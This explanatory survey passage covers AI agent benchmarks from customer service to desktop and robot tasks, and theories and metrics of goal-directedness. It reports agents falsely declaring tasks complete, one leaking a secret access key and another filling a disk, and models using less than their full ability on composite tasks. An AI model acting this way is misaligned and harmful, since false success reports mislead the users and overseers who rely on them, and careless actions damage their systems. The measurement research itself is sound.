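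Two larger benchmarks appeared in the summer of 2023. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combined eight environments, including versions of ALFWorld and WebShop, and found that the leading commercial models performed far better than the open ones. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set 812 tasks on replica websites. People completed 78% of them and the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%, a much wider gap than WebShop had shown a year earlier.

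### Customer service in 2026

Current models pass most of the customer-service tasks that researchers set them. τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecoms tasks, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). *XYEval* (2026) tested five models on τ²-bench under normal conditions and under misleading suggestions. Each cell below gives the normal success rate first and the rate under misleading suggestions second.

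| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0% / 64.0% | 88.6% / 79.0% | 93.0% / 94.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0% / 52.0% | 89.5% / 78.1% | 87.7% / 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0% / 42.0% | 87.7% / 66.7% | 96.5% / 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% / 44.0% | 85.1% / 58.8% | 97.4% / 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.0% / 42.0% | 80.7% / 53.5% | 92.1% / 65.8% |

On the original τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and a third of the airline tasks. Agents have clearly improved since then, but comparing scores doesn't show by how much. Faulty answer keys in the original capped airline scores at roughly 70%, so a score of 90% must be partly due to better keys. An agent could also pass 24 of the airline tasks by doing nothing. If those tasks are still in the set, about half of the passes in a 90% score required no action.

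The second figure in each cell shows the effect of misleading suggestions. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 24 of its 45 airline successes and GPT-5.5 lost 19. Claude Opus 4.8 held up best, and in telecoms three of the five models were almost unaffected. In 2023, GPT-4 could disregard most of the bad advice it received in ALFWorld, but that advice often plainly had nothing to do with the task, such as putting a hand towel on the countertop when the goal was to clean a bar of soap. A wrong suggestion in customer service can sound sensible, and an agent whose job is to be helpful has some reason to follow it.

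Difficult customers also lower scores. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) simulates emotional customers and counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met this stricter standard on an average of 32.2% of tasks across ten areas of service, from 17.1% in telecoms to 44.3% in retail.

### Desktop work, short and long

When the computer-use benchmark OSWorld appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best agent completed 12%. Agents have since passed the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the repaired version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best agent at 90.2%. These scores are single-run results or averages, which don't measure whether an agent can repeat a success. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and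 colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs but solved only 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts.

Those tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaces them with 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another language model, before submitting.

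The test checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An agent earns partial credit for each checkpoint it meets, but completes the task only if it meets the strict standard for the whole task. In the results below, the first three models could make several tool calls in one step, while the others made one at a time.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
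|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the short tasks. The extra opportunities to go wrong in a long task do not fully explain the pattern. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 55%, its chance of meeting all of them would be 0.55²⁷, or about one in ten million. The model actually finished a fifth of the long tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks, with nearly everything right in some and the model going wrong early in others.

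Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group contains only a small part of the 108 tasks, but the decline is steep.

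Newer models have scored higher than the June results. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a page of benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% of tasks completed and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%. According to Steel.dev, another site that collects scores, Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading. A new version of the benchmark came out in August, so the rise from 20.6% to 44.3% may not be entirely due to better models.

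Some of the highest published numbers are partial scores, which are easily mistaken for success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the company's new model, claims the best results so far in computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev identifies Astra's figure as a partial score on a subset of the tasks that can run offline. Two other systems had partial scores of about 73%, but Simular's agent completed only 28% of tasks and Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, completed 33%. Astra may finish tasks more often than these systems, but we cannot determine that from its partial score.

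The results for Claude Opus 5 also show that a model can get more of the work right without completing more tasks. On Snorkel AI's page, its partial score rises from 68.9% at the "high" setting to 73.1% at the next setting up, while the share of completed tasks falls from 36.9% to 33.3%. That fall is about four of the 108 tasks and could be chance.

### Robot arms

In ALFWorld, an agent picks up soap by writing "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1", and the simulator carries out the action. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to aim a robot's gripper themselves. They look at camera images of a simulated scene, send the robot arm a target position, inspect the result and send the next one. The 22 tasks include household chores, assembly, puzzles and laboratory procedures. For example, to set up a machine that copies DNA, the agent must place a plate, close the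 lid, secure the latch and turn a knob. One assembly task requires the agent to place a beam with a sideways error of no more than 0.6 mm.

Each agent attempted each task from the same five random starting arrangements, which makes 110 runs. The main "success rate" is the average share of subtasks completed, so it is a partial score, as in OSWorld 2.0. The study also counts how often an agent ended a run because it believed the task was done, and how often that belief was wrong. The last column is the first count minus the second, which gives a rough count of whole tasks that the agent both finished and recognised as finished. All four agents here used the same interface, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene in which they could test a gripper position before moving the robot.

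| Agent | Subtasks completed | Runs ended as done | Of these, wrongly | Finished and recognised, of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.8% | 60 | 20 | 40 (36%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.6% | 64 | 26 | 38 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.3% | 57 | 34 | 23 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 24 | 15 | 9 (8%) |

The two leaders differ clearly in partial credit but almost not at all in whole tasks completed. These scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent with the same interface scored 96.7% on three simple tasks, and another study in which Astra scored 22.5% on 42 tasks.

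The interface made less difference than one might expect. With plain colour and depth images, Astra completed 48.3% of subtasks and cost $14 per run, compared with $32 with the richer display. The richer display helped Claude Fable 5.1 more, raising its score from 36.8% to 43.6%.

Misunderstanding the scene caused the final failure in only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. More often, an agent chose a poor way to grasp or push an object, or chose a good one and missed by a few millimetres. Repeated attempts helped. Astra had completed 34% of subtasks after one try at each and 50% after five or more.

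In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues let Astra study one of its own successful runs before it attempted the same task in a new arrangement. On five tasks it had sometimes solved before, its average score rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, and the number of fully solved runs rose from 19 to 32 out of 50. On a sixth task, assembling a gamepad, it had failed all five times and so had no success to study. It wrote itself instructions based on those failures and solved the task in three of five new runs. After revising the instructions, it solved all five. Five runs are very few, but they suggest that an agent can score zero because it lacks a method it is able to find for itself.

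### Old failures and persistent ones

Vicuna scored zero in 2023 because its commands were malformed, and one of METR's agents gave up a task after a single invalid command. Neither failure is prominent in the 2026 studies. On OSWorld 2.0, the leading models averaged between about 150 and 600 tool calls per task, which a model that regularly garbled its commands could hardly sustain. The benchmark's designers say that these agents no longer fail at basic screen control or coding.

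Endless loops have also become much rarer. For one of METR's agents in 2023, more than half of the failed tasks ended in a loop, and Kinniment and colleagues doubted that larger models would predictably fix the problem. Agents that weren't language models also looped, and Yang and colleagues printed a game in which a small imitation-trained agent went to the same shelf dozens of times in a row. In the activity logs for OSWorld 2.0, pointless repetition almost never makes up more than 2% of a model's actions.

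Agents still repeat themselves in a subtler way, varying their commands but keeping the same bad approach. In RoboARCade, when GPT-5.6 Sol tried again after a wrong approach, its next approach was also wrong 76% of the time, and it completed the subtask only 2% of the time. Astra's next approach was also wrong on 48% of such retries, and it completed the subtask on 22%. Many of Astra's failures also came from stalling on one approach until it ran out of time or steps.

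The persistent failures on OSWorld 2.0 concern what the agent knows about the state of its task. Agents did worst when they had to recover a fact that the instruction left out, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting records or notice a change while they were working. In the expense claim, an agent may fill in every field competently and still submit the wrong amount because it never read the new email. Agents also guessed when they could have asked the user, and they used less than 7% of their actions to recover from and repair errors. The designers compared the models' behaviour using one run per task, so they treat these patterns as descriptions and not as proven causes, but results from RoboARCade suggest the same patterns.

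In some runs, the agent achieved a good result but did damage in the process. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site, along with a secret access key in one of the files. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk.

Of the ways agents fail, falsely reporting success has changed least in kind since 2023. When GPT-3.5 ended an ALFWorld game, it had completed the task about one time in twelve. When Astra ended a run in RoboARCade, where the tasks are far harder, it had succeeded two times in three. Agents have therefore become much better at judging when they are done, but they still often get it wrong. One agent reported that a nut was lying flat around its peg, "confirming the task is complete", when it had never put the nut in place. Studying a successful run did not reduce the number of false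 reports. On the five tasks that Astra repeated, 19 of its 50 original runs ran out of time or steps, compared with only six after it had studied an example. False reports of success ended 12 runs both before and after, so their share of its failures rose from 39% to 67%.

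## What counts as goal-directed behaviour

A success rate measures how often an agent reached a goal, but not whether the goal influenced what the agent did. An agent can succeed by following a fixed routine, or pursue the goal competently and still fail. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of goal-directedness, and some runs count as goal-directed under one definition but not another.

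### Goals and habits

Psychologists use a devaluation test to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit by changing the value of the outcome. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then lets it eat until it wants no more. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing for the food, but if it carries on, the pressing has become a habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes goal-directed behaviour as selecting actions by their outcomes, and habitual behaviour as running automatically and responding little to the value of the goal. The paper also lists other signs of goal-directedness, such as focusing on relevant information and ignoring distractions.

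An office assistant agent has no appetite, so the value of an outcome has to come from its instructions. Suppose it has found a free slot in Helen Marsh's calendar when the user writes that the meeting is no longer needed. The message changes the value of a booking but not the calendar or the tools. An agent that reads the message and books the slot anyway is behaving like the rat that keeps pressing. Success rates from before the message could not have distinguished this agent from one that would stop.

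### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for beliefs and desires that requires no knowledge of a system's internal workings. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour well. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett also requires the strategy to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This rules out a thermometer, because attributing desires to it adds nothing to an account of how it works.

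Attributing a goal to the office assistant may help a good deal in predicting its behaviour. Someone who assumes that the assistant wants to book the meeting can predict that it will look for another time if 15:00 is taken. They couldn't predict this from the scaffold's code, because the scaffold runs whatever command the model writes. If such predictions usually come true, the assistant has the goal in Dennett's sense, so having a goal is a matter of degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post that summarises Dennett's argument, recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems "are agents" and instead debate how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

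*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and makes one move. MEG measures how much better one can predict that move by assuming the mouse is trying to reach the cheese than by guessing at random.

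The calculation starts with a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a value, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to describe how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. In this example, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × the move's expected utility). When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it comes closer to always making the best move. The last step is to find the behaviour in this set that best predicts what the mouse actually does:

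MEG(π, U) = max over π′ in Π(U) of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa(D)) − log(1/n(D)) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. Π(U) is the set of predicted policies, D is a decision, Pa(D) is the information the decision depends on, and n(D) is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions.

Take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to β = log 2. The average log probability of the prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess it is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. The same formula gives the scores of some other mice:

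| Behaviour | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always moves right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row, which never gets the cheese, scores as high as the one that always does because it is equally unlikely to be moving at random. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score. They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 20 moves, the odds in favour of cheese-seeking are typically nearly 50 to 1 for the 80% mouse, and about a million to one for the perfect mouse.

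With a flexible enough set of utility functions, MEG gives any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. For a shopping agent, it is better to measure the purchase together with the instruction. An agent that buys a lamp or a kettle as instructed would look indifferent if one measured only whether it bought lamps.

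Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour. In a larger grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four. The best policy for that target then scored lower on goal-directedness, because more policies could reach the target without aiming at it. An airline task that an agent can pass by doing nothing is an extreme example of an easy goal.

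MEG is hard to compute in large environments. Xu and Rivera propose a simpler family of definitions in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is close to the best policy for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states.

### Ability and its use

The 80% mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care much about cheese. Its MEG is 0.19 in either case. Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, and his colleagues wanted a measure that would separate the two explanations. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

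GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of the agent's capabilities − random return)

where return is the agent's average score on the task. A value of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A negative value means that it did worse than chance, and a value above 1 means that the researchers misjudged its abilities.

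In one of their tasks, the agent must build the tallest two-block tower it can from blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. Suppose that randomly chosen blocks give an average tower of 15 cm, that the agent could average 17.5 cm by making full use of its abilities, and that it averages 16.5 cm. Then GD = (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A second agent that also averages 16.5 cm, but measures too poorly to do any better, scores 1 because it is making full use of its abilities.

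The 17.5 cm has to be estimated. Everitt and colleagues first recorded the agent's errors when its whole task was to measure a single block. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and stacks them. This method assumes that a model tries harder on a short, isolated task than when the same work is part of a longer one. If it also makes less than its full effort on the isolated task, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. The agent must also understand how the parts of the task fit together, or a low score may only reflect poor planning.

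The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to give short answers or finish promptly, and either tendency can conflict with measuring each block ten times. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed on at least some tasks.

### Desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on an agent's internal design. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language model with a scaffold and a written backstory that includes its goals. The scaffold records the resident's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". The model rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of planning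 a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the others and asking what activities they would like. Their answers influenced the plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires according to most of the leading theories. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner fits this description. Jerry Fodor's theory requires internal states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that roughly obey the everyday psychology of belief and desire. The sentences in the memory stream meet the first two conditions directly, and the scaffold makes them meet the third. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mention Auto-GPT and BabyAGI as possible examples but warn that differences in design may matter.

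Some theories of belief and desire are more demanding. If desiring that something be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, an agent without conscious experience has no desires. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief, such an agent could be at most a borderline believer. A theory that defines mental states by the details of human cognition might also imply that it has no beliefs or desires.

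One could object that the goal is only text that the model continues. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that predicting text can involve inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions of an agent that would produce it. On that view, the words "you want to hold a party" may work like the opening of a short story, and the model may write what a party planner would do next without having the goal itself.

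Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account attributes the desire to the whole system, so it can apply even if the model only predicts what a party planner would do. The scaffold carries out the prediction by sending the invitations, and the agent's next steps depend on the replies. By contrast, when a novelist imagines what a murderer would do, no one carries it out. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) argues that stored sentences count as beliefs and desires because of the roles that the architecture gives them, so their English wording alone is not enough. For example, if a faulty scaffold reversed every stored goal before passing it to the model, the file would record the opposite of what the agent pursued.

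A more practical version of the objection is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. They suggest in reply that each session may create a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour. The first reply suits tool-using agents, since each run has its own instruction, but it doesn't help if rewording the same instruction changes what the agent tries to do. If the second is right, the agent's real goal isn't the one in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as inconclusive.

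Researchers can test the objection by changing features of a task that shouldn't matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on moving through grid mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. Arghal and colleagues then added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The goal in the prompt still guided most of the agent's moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the key distracted it because the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

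### Three hard cases

Suppose a shopping agent can choose among five search queries, only one of which finds the right lamp. It tries a wrong one, gets no results and keeps entering the same words. On Dennett's test, there is little reason to say that it is pursuing the lamp, because we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it copies its last command, whereas assuming that it wants the lamp would lead us to expect a new query. If the agent could find the right query when given only that task, its score on Everitt and colleagues' measure is (0 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = −0.25, which is negative because random choices would succeed a fifth of the time. MEG for a single choice of query is log 5 − log 4, or about 0.22, out of a maximum of 1.61. With the optional minus sign, it becomes −0.22.

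Some tests of motivation measure how long a person keeps trying. Everitt and colleagues warn that this measure cannot distinguish deliberate effort in a language model from a loop in its output. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, telling them apart when an agent repeats a failed search would require reading the agent's memory. If the scaffold dropped the record of the failure to make room in the prompt, repeating the search was a sensible way to pursue the goal. If the record is still there and the agent ignores it, the stored goal is not guiding its choice of search.

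A memorised script raises the opposite problem, because it succeeds. Suppose a program replays a fixed list of commands to find a mug, wash it and put it on a desk. As long as the mug always starts in the same place, the program completes the task and gets full marks on both MEG and Everitt and colleagues' measure. It resembles the mouse that always moves right, which scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right and 0 if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Moving the mug would expose the script, as would asking for a dirty mug, which is a devaluation test. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, the program isn't goal-directed even if neither change is made, because it contains no stored goal that causes its actions.

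Researchers cannot simply look inside a language model to see whether it follows a script, so they have to test whether its skill extends to cases missing from its training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment with a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers trained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it played those games just as well as the others. This rules out pure memorisation of games, although a model can have a general skill without having winning as a goal.

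The accounts differ most on a capable agent that stops early. Suppose an agent preparing an expense claim finds one plausible receipt, doesn't look for the others and submits the wrong amount. If it can find all the receipts when that is its only task, it scores below 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, which was designed to detect this kind of shortfall. Its MEG would be no higher than that of an agent that behaved the same way but lacked the skill. Under Dennett's test, it might have a different goal, since "wants to submit a claim with little effort" predicts its behaviour better than "wants to submit a correct claim". On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, it may still desire a correct claim, but there is no scale for measuring how strong that desire is.

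An experiment could help distinguish weak pursuit of the given goal from strong pursuit of an easier one. If the agent checks every receipt only when a single tool call can fetch them all, saving effort is the better explanation for its behaviour.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, rather than a property the system has by itself. They direct most of their objections at maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

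Rajcic and Søgaard begin with goals that an agent cannot reach or cannot miss. If the grid contains no cheese, no route is better than another, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every mouse appears to be seeking the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is 0 for any goal that the agent's decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed.

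The best reply is that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, and these grids provide none. A score of 0 then leaves open whether the mouse is goal-directed, so it should be tested in a grid where its choices matter. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with such cases, because it accounts for what the agent can do. Strictly, though, the formula gives no score here, because its denominator is zero if full use of the agent's abilities is no better than chance.

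The second objection concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A shopping agent may be trying to buy the lamp the user described, buy any lamp under forty dollars, or pass the benchmark's test. Any of these goals could lead to the same purchase.

Experiments can distinguish between many such candidates, for example by replacing the cheese with other food or changing the benchmark's test without changing the instruction. MEG can also compare them. In the cliff experiment, the best policy headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained it better than the official goal did. But another of MacDermott and colleagues' results supports Rajcic and Søgaard. If an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG for that state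 is at least as high as for the outcome. A high score for reaching the checkout therefore cannot show whether the agent wants to own the lamp or only to reach the checkout. No finite set of experiments can eliminate every alternative, but in practice researchers need to rule out only those that would lead to different behaviour in the situations they care about.

Rajcic and Søgaard's third objection is that MEG's framework models a single agent, but agents influence one another. In a grid with two mice competing for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game-theoretic alternatives quickly become too large to compute.

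This is a serious obstacle to calculating an exact score, but Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. Researchers can also hold the other agent fixed. τ-bench does this approximately by having one language model play every customer, which makes the customer part of the environment. The resulting score applies only to that kind of customer.

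Examining a network's internals may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it.

Arghal and colleagues had more success looking for the agent's picture of its surroundings instead of its goal. They decoded a rough map of the maze from the network's activity and checked the agent's moves against it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. Many of the errors may therefore have come from the agent pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. The evidence is limited because the decoded maps got about a quarter of the squares wrong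 and editing the activity at a single layer did not change the agent's moves. Unlike a success rate, the method can still distinguish an agent with a mistaken map from one without a goal.

Every score depends on a choice of goal, variables and comparison behaviour, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out. Once researchers state those choices, others can repeat the measurement and check whether it predicts what the agent does next. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject using scores this way, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where those assumptions hold. They would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations, observing how persistently they act and how they respond to changing constraints, without first deciding what goals the agents have.

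## Tests of whether agents use their abilities for the goal they are given

Everitt and colleagues' measure compares an agent's results with what its abilities would allow. They applied it to models that stack blocks in a simulated world. Arghal and colleagues compared an agent's moves through a maze with the best possible ones and looked in the network's activity for a map and a plan of the route.

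### Separating effort from ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an earlier interim report with almost the same title as Everitt and colleagues' paper, treated intention and competence as two parts of goal-directedness and scored them together. A low score could therefore mean that a model was either unable or unwilling to do the task. In one test, the agent ran a simulated business and had to choose the most profitable options within a budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than GPT-4o, largely because it kept exceeding the budget. GPT-4o did poorly when the most profitable options were illegal or went against company values, possibly because of its training to avoid harm.

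Everitt and colleagues built a text-based world of three, four or five blocks. The agent types one action at a time, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and the program returns the new state. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If one block is 9.5 cm tall and another 9.0 cm, comparing one reading of each gives the wrong order about 35% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each reduces this to about 11%.

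The agents attempted four composite tasks, each made up of parts that can also serve as tasks by themselves:

| Composite task | What the agent must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
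| Plan and execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, solve the problem and build the towers | All five |

In the last two tasks, the program also has a 20% chance of replacing each action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to each reply.

As with the two-block tower, a simulated agent provides the estimate of what full effort would achieve. For the cognitive effort task, this agent considers as many arrangements as the model could list when asked only to list them. It calculates their heights with errors like the model's and picks the arrangement that seems best. It then departs from that choice by as many blocks as the model did when picking from a complete list. The average result over 10,000 simulations counts as a score of 1.

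For example, blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm allow three arrangements, since any one of them can stand alone while the other two form the second tower. The block standing alone is always the shorter tower, so the best result is 9.35 cm. Suppose a model's only weakness is that it can generate just two of the three arrangements. It will miss the best one a third of the time and average about 8.87 cm even at full effort. If it also averages 8.87 cm on the real task, it scores 1.

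Agents can also make mistakes when they build. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly worked out that the tallest of three blocks should stand alone, but then stacked it on another block and declared the task done. The shorter of its two towers was 5.1 cm tall, when its plan would have made it 8.9 cm.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask from 30 random starting points for each number of blocks.

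### What the agents did with the blocks

Models fell short of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height in this environment. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a suboptimal pair of towers.

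Taking fewer readings can also be efficient. An agent building the tallest tower only needs to know which blocks are tallest, so it can ignore a block that is clearly short. In another run, the same model took four readings of each of the two leading blocks and one of each of the others, and built the best tower. The score does not penalise this because it compares the towers, not the number of readings. But most models that took fewer readings did not then arrange the blocks optimally.

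Another possible explanation is that models perform worse with longer prompts. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the three Gemini models through the parts of a task in order in a single conversation, which made the prompt at least as long as in the composite task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so prompt length cannot be the full explanation. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse with long prompts in some settings.

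No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task. On the composite task they did no better than the other models, so their scores were lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all four tasks use blocks, and the combined task contains every part of the other three. A model that shows little goal-directedness on these tasks might show more on a different kind of task, such as one involving receipts. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of subject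 areas.

They also tried to change the model's effort by adding a sentence to the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the information gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its abilities would have allowed. In two sample runs where it only had to measure one block, one with each message, it took five readings both times.

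A change in effort after such a message is hard to interpret. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss experiments that use text to make a model seem anxious or sad. The model has learned from human writing how people respond to such text, so it may produce the expected response without having anything like the human state. The same could be true of a message that discourages effort. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result from the text alone. If those models predict both the direction and size of the result, the experiment cannot show whether the tested model's state changed or the model only continued a familiar kind of writing.

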